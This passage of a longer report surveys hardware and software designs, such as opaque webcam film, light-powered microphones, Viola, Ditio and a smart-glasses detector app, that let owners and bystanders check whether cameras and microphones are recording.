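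Researchers designed a thin film that sits over a laptop's camera lens and is opaque unless a current passes through it. A small sensor detects the camera's light, and the film turns opaque when the light goes out or the film's battery runs out. If an intruder ran the camera with its light off, as was possible on some old MacBooks, the pictures would show only a blur. The film has no data connection to the laptop, so neither an intruder nor an AI agent can signal it to turn clear from there.

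In an early version, the film also cleared by itself when the camera light came on. One participant pointed out that an intruder who could switch on the light could then clear the film. In the final version, the user has to press a button to clear the film, and a tone sounds when the film changes.

Twenty people who had forgotten their own covers then watched videos of the final version and of an ordinary cover. They rated how strongly they agreed that each cover would always be closed when they wanted it to be. The median was 5 out of 5 for the new cover and 3 for the ordinary one. Both got 4 for hiding the lens completely. Nobody in the study used the device, and over half of the participants across the project had a background in computer science. The ratings show that people who already worry about their webcams find the idea convincing. It is still unknown how well the cover would work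 over months of daily use, with a battery that needs charging every day.

People also trusted a bulkier version with a sliding, motorized cover more than the film, because they could see and hear the cover move. One participant asked about the film, "How would I know that it was working?" Tom, in the next chair, would find it even harder to tell. Neither version stops Ines from pressing the button or peeling off the cover whenever she likes.

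### Microphones that need a deliberate act

Sound is harder to block than light, so researchers have tried cutting the microphone's power instead. Many smart speaker owners already do this by unplugging the speaker, even when it has a mute button, but then they have to wait for it to restart. *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2021) tested two devices in 24 households, one that cut power to the speaker and one that disabled recording at its microphones. The researchers found trade-offs between privacy, usefulness and convenience, and people also cared about how the devices looked.

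Ahmad and colleagues had proposed "tangible privacy" for bystanders a year earlier. According to a 2026 overview by Do and colleagues, the idea is that people will worry less about someone else's device if its privacy controls are physical and easy to understand. Ahmad's group later proposed a smart speaker whose microphone cable visibly disconnects when the owner mutes it. They tested it in a survey with virtual prototypes, which measured people's opinions of the design but not their behavior around a real speaker.

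*Powering for Privacy* (Do, Arora and colleagues, 2023) presents Candid Mic, a working microphone built on the same principle. It has no battery and sits in a hinged case with light-powered cells inside. Opening the case exposes the cells to light and connects them to the microphone through the hinge. Closing it visibly breaks that connection. A patch on the case also turns from magenta to green when it receives power.

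Sixteen people with privacy concerns about smart speakers tried both Candid Mic and the mute button on an Amazon Echo Dot. They trusted Candid Mic significantly more not to pick up sound when muted, explaining that they could check the break in the power supply themselves. The study measured trust rather than security, and the Echo's button may well work just as reliably. If so, Candid Mic's advantage is that people can confirm it is muted without relying on the manufacturer.

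A visible break can mislead people too. Do and colleagues warn of "privacy theater", in which a company adds an impressive physical control that changes little. Their example is a version of Candid Mic with a hidden energy store, which would keep working after the power appeared to be off. The table therefore gives only "partly" for the maker. They suggest selling smart speakers without built-in microphones, so that buyers could choose a microphone from a company with no interest in the recordings. A similar separation may help explain why Apple's orange dot is believable, since Apple uses it to show what other companies' apps are doing. By contrast, the maker of a smart speaker usually controls both the microphone and the light meant to reassure people about it.

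If Ines had a Candid Mic on her desk, Tom could see that it was closed and reasonably conclude that it wasn't picking him up. But he would learn nothing about the microphones in her laptop and phone, and Ines could open the case once he looked away.

The same group has also designed a contactless card that can't be read until its owner presses a spot on it. Pressing the spot pushes coloured, conductive liquid across a gap in the card's antenna. Seventeen people trusted it more than an ordinary card, with or without a protective wallet. Tom has no similar way to stop his face or voice from being recorded.

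### Lights and logs that programs cannot override

Phones and glasses need a camera or microphone ready at short notice, so some researchers have tried to make their software more trustworthy instead. Mirzamohammadi and Amiri Sani (2016), in *Viola*, built a system that enforces a simple rule:

microphone recording → light blinking

Software turns on a sensor or a light by writing a value to a small memory cell in the hardware. Viola checks each write before it takes effect, and if the write would break the rule, Viola blocks it and restarts the phone. The researchers also produced a computer-checked proof that the checks reject every write that breaks the rule and no others, provided their description of the hardware is correct.

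This rule still allows the light to blink when nothing is recording. An intruder could set off so many false alarms that the owner stopped paying attention, so a later version also enforces the reverse:

microphone recording ↔ light blinking

Now neither may change without the other. Viola therefore holds back the first change until the second arrives, then makes both together.

The cost is tiny. On a Nexus 5 phone, a check lengthened one of these writes from about 2 to 8 microseconds, and while the camera was running there was one roughly every 19,300 microseconds. The extra work therefore took up

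(8 − 2) ÷ 19,300 ≈ 0.03%

of the time, and the camera recorded as smoothly as before.

Viola's protection depends on where it runs. On the phones it was part of the core of the operating system, so it stopped ordinary apps but not an intruder who had taken over that core. On a test board, the researchers put it in a separate layer beneath the operating system, where it should survive such an intruder. Viola treats an AI agent like any other program, and even an agent with wide permissions couldn't record with the light off. But an owner can still alter the hardware, and the maker has to install Viola.

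Viola also can't reliably warn anyone except the person holding the phone. *Ditio* (Mirzamohammadi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes a log that another person can check afterwards. In its example, the host of a confidential meeting wants assurance that nobody's phone recorded it. Each guest turns on logging at the start. The phone logs when its camera and microphone are in use, encrypts the log and seals it with a code that reveals any later change. It also numbers the log files, so a missing one leaves a gap. A guest who never turned on logging has nothing to show, and the host can treat that as a violation.

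The researchers tested this on a Nexus 5's camera. They used the camera during a period when recording was forbidden, and their checking tool detected the violation. Logging didn't noticeably slow the camera, but it increased the phone's power use by up to 17% during filming, so a battery that would have lasted an hour would last about 51 minutes (60 ÷ 1.17). In a meeting where the camera stayed off, the increase would be much smaller.

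This test is limited evidence because the phone ran a simplified version, which protects the log only if the operating system has not been compromised. The full version protects the log even from a compromised operating system, but it ran only on a development board. Both versions require trust in the maker. Neither can detect a second, hidden device, and the researchers say that a host worried about one may need to search people. Guests also give up some privacy, because whoever checks the logs learns when they used their cameras.

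Ditio suits a rule like "nobody records in this room". It would be less useful to Tom after the call with the supplier, because Ines's log would show that her microphone was on throughout, as everyone expected, but not that a meeting assistant was transcribing the audio from it.

Devices that wait for a spoken command need a different approach, because their microphones can never be fully off. In *Hey Kimya, Is My Smart Speaker Spying on Me?*, De Vaere and Perrig propose "isolation and amnesia". They applied it to wake-word detection software with little extra load and no hardware changes. This could protect people around a smart speaker whether or not they noticed it, but a guest couldn't tell a speaker with this protection from one without it.

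### Warnings by radio

Camera glasses send out short Bluetooth messages even when their light is off, and these messages include a number identifying the manufacturer. The Android app Nearby Glasses detects the messages and alerts its user. Its developer, Yves Jeanrenaud, made it after reading about people who used Meta's glasses to film others without consent, according to 404 Media's *This App Warns You if Someone Is Wearing Smart Glasses Nearby*. The glasses broadcast the number for technical reasons, not to warn anyone, so the app works without the cooperation of the wearer or the maker. Among the other designs, only independent tests share this advantage.

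Help Net Security's *Android app uses Bluetooth signals to detect nearby smart glasses* explains that the app looks for the company numbers of Meta, Snap and Luxottica, which manufactures the Ray-Ban glasses. By default, it detects signals from roughly 10 to 15 metres away in the open and 3 to 10 metres indoors. In a busy café, dozens of people could be that close, and the alert doesn't show which of them has the glasses.

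False alarms are likely because a company uses the same number for its other products. *Nearby Glasses* (Jeanrenaud, 2026) gives virtual-reality headsets as an example. There seem to be no published tests of the app's accuracy, but invented figures show the problem. Suppose four pairs of camera glasses and six other products from the same companies come within range of Tom's phone in one day. The app detects three of the pairs and all six other products, so Tom gets nine alerts, three of them for camera glasses. If one of those three wearers is filming him, only one alert in nine comes from a device that is recording him.

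A false alarm can harm someone else too. Jeanrenaud tells users not to harass anybody, and warns that harassment may be a more serious offence than wearing the glasses. If a headset in somebody's bag set off the alarm, Tom could easily confront a person wearing ordinary spectacles.

The app can also miss nearby smart glasses, because people's bodies and other obstacles weaken the signal and its default list covers only a few companies. Jeanrenaud doesn't want people to "feel falsely secure", according to Gizmodo's *Want to Know if Glassholes Are Using Smart Glasses Near You*, and calls the app "a tech solution to a social problem exaggerated by tech".

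The app also helps only people who have installed it and are carrying an Android phone. Wang and colleagues criticize many earlier tools for bystanders because people would have to carry special equipment in case they met a camera. An app is much less trouble, since most people already carry a phone, but children and people who have never heard of smart glasses are unlikely to install it. It may be most useful to blind people, many of whom want a sound or vibration when a camera is near. An alert that the camera was recording would be even more useful, but every maker of smart glasses would have to build it in.

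### Signed statements and outside tests

Cryptographic attestation lets a device prove certain facts about itself to another computer. A chip inside the device holds a secret key that the owner can't extract, and uses it to sign a statement about, for example, which software is running. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since.

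Researchers first wanted hard-to-fake signals for sensors because users can cheat. In their 2010 workshop paper *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message*, Saroiu and Wolman point out that people can easily fake a location or alter a photo, and describe two ways to make such readings trustworthy. In *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things*, Haider and Rinner (2018) propose lightweight hardware protections for the data and for the privacy of people's sensor use.

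A signature can show that a photo is genuine, but a bystander like Tom wants to know that there is no photo, and the absence of a signed one doesn't prove that. To show that a camera was off between two and three o'clock, a device needs a complete record of that hour. Ditio tries to provide such a record. Speed isn't the obstacle, since in Ditio's test a device took about 86 milliseconds to prove its identity to a server and agree on a key for sealing its log.

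Tom would have to trust the maker, which usually installs the key and could have the chip sign a false statement. An honest maker can stop owners from changing the statement, but not from using another camera. Tom would also need a phone he trusts to receive the statement and match it to the right pair of glasses.

Independent testing is the main check on makers. A tester can buy the product, take it apart and compare its behaviour with what the company promises. Testers have found problems that the companies' descriptions didn't mention, including the flaw in the old MacBook cameras and the coverings that hide the light on Meta's glasses without stopping the camera. Their findings also help people who will never inspect a device themselves.

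Tests can still miss a fault. A camera light that fails 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of coming on every time in a test that switches the camera on 100 times (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Deliberate cheating is harder to catch than a random fault. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut pollution only while it was running.

A later software update could also undo a safeguard that worked when the tester checked it. Encryption can hide what a device sends to its maker, as Hamburg's investigators found. Tom can learn little from even a thorough test of new camera glasses if the owner of the pair in front of him has paid someone to disable the light.

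### What a passer-by can check

Most of this research is about people and their own devices. Owners can watch the film turn opaque or look at the hinge, but a passer-by can't inspect hardware from a distance. The film over the webcam is 11 millimetres square, so from five metres away it looks about a quarter as wide as the full moon, and Tom would have trouble telling whether it was clear or opaque. He has no way of seeing whether a phone is running Viola.

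Do and colleagues think that bystanders might trust an owner more if they could see for themselves that the device wasn't recording, but acknowledge that the physical controls proposed so far depend on the owner doing something for the bystander's benefit. One of their examples, a head-worn camera that can close a physical shutter in sensitive situations, would help people nearby only if the wearer had bought one. They reject building trust as a goal where an employer or the police watch people without their consent.

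Even perfect proof that a camera is off applies only to that moment. Ines could have filmed Tom a minute before she closed the shutter and could open it again a minute later. The EDPB points out that people may feel uneasy and behave less spontaneously simply because someone near them could start filming.

Proof that a camera is off also doesn't show how companies use the recordings they already have. Do and colleagues suggest that one answer might be electronics that people can physically destroy, so they can see that the data are gone. That might reassure someone whose data exist only on that device. But if Ines destroyed her glasses' memory in front of Tom, he still couldn't tell whether a copy of the recording had already reached a company's servers.
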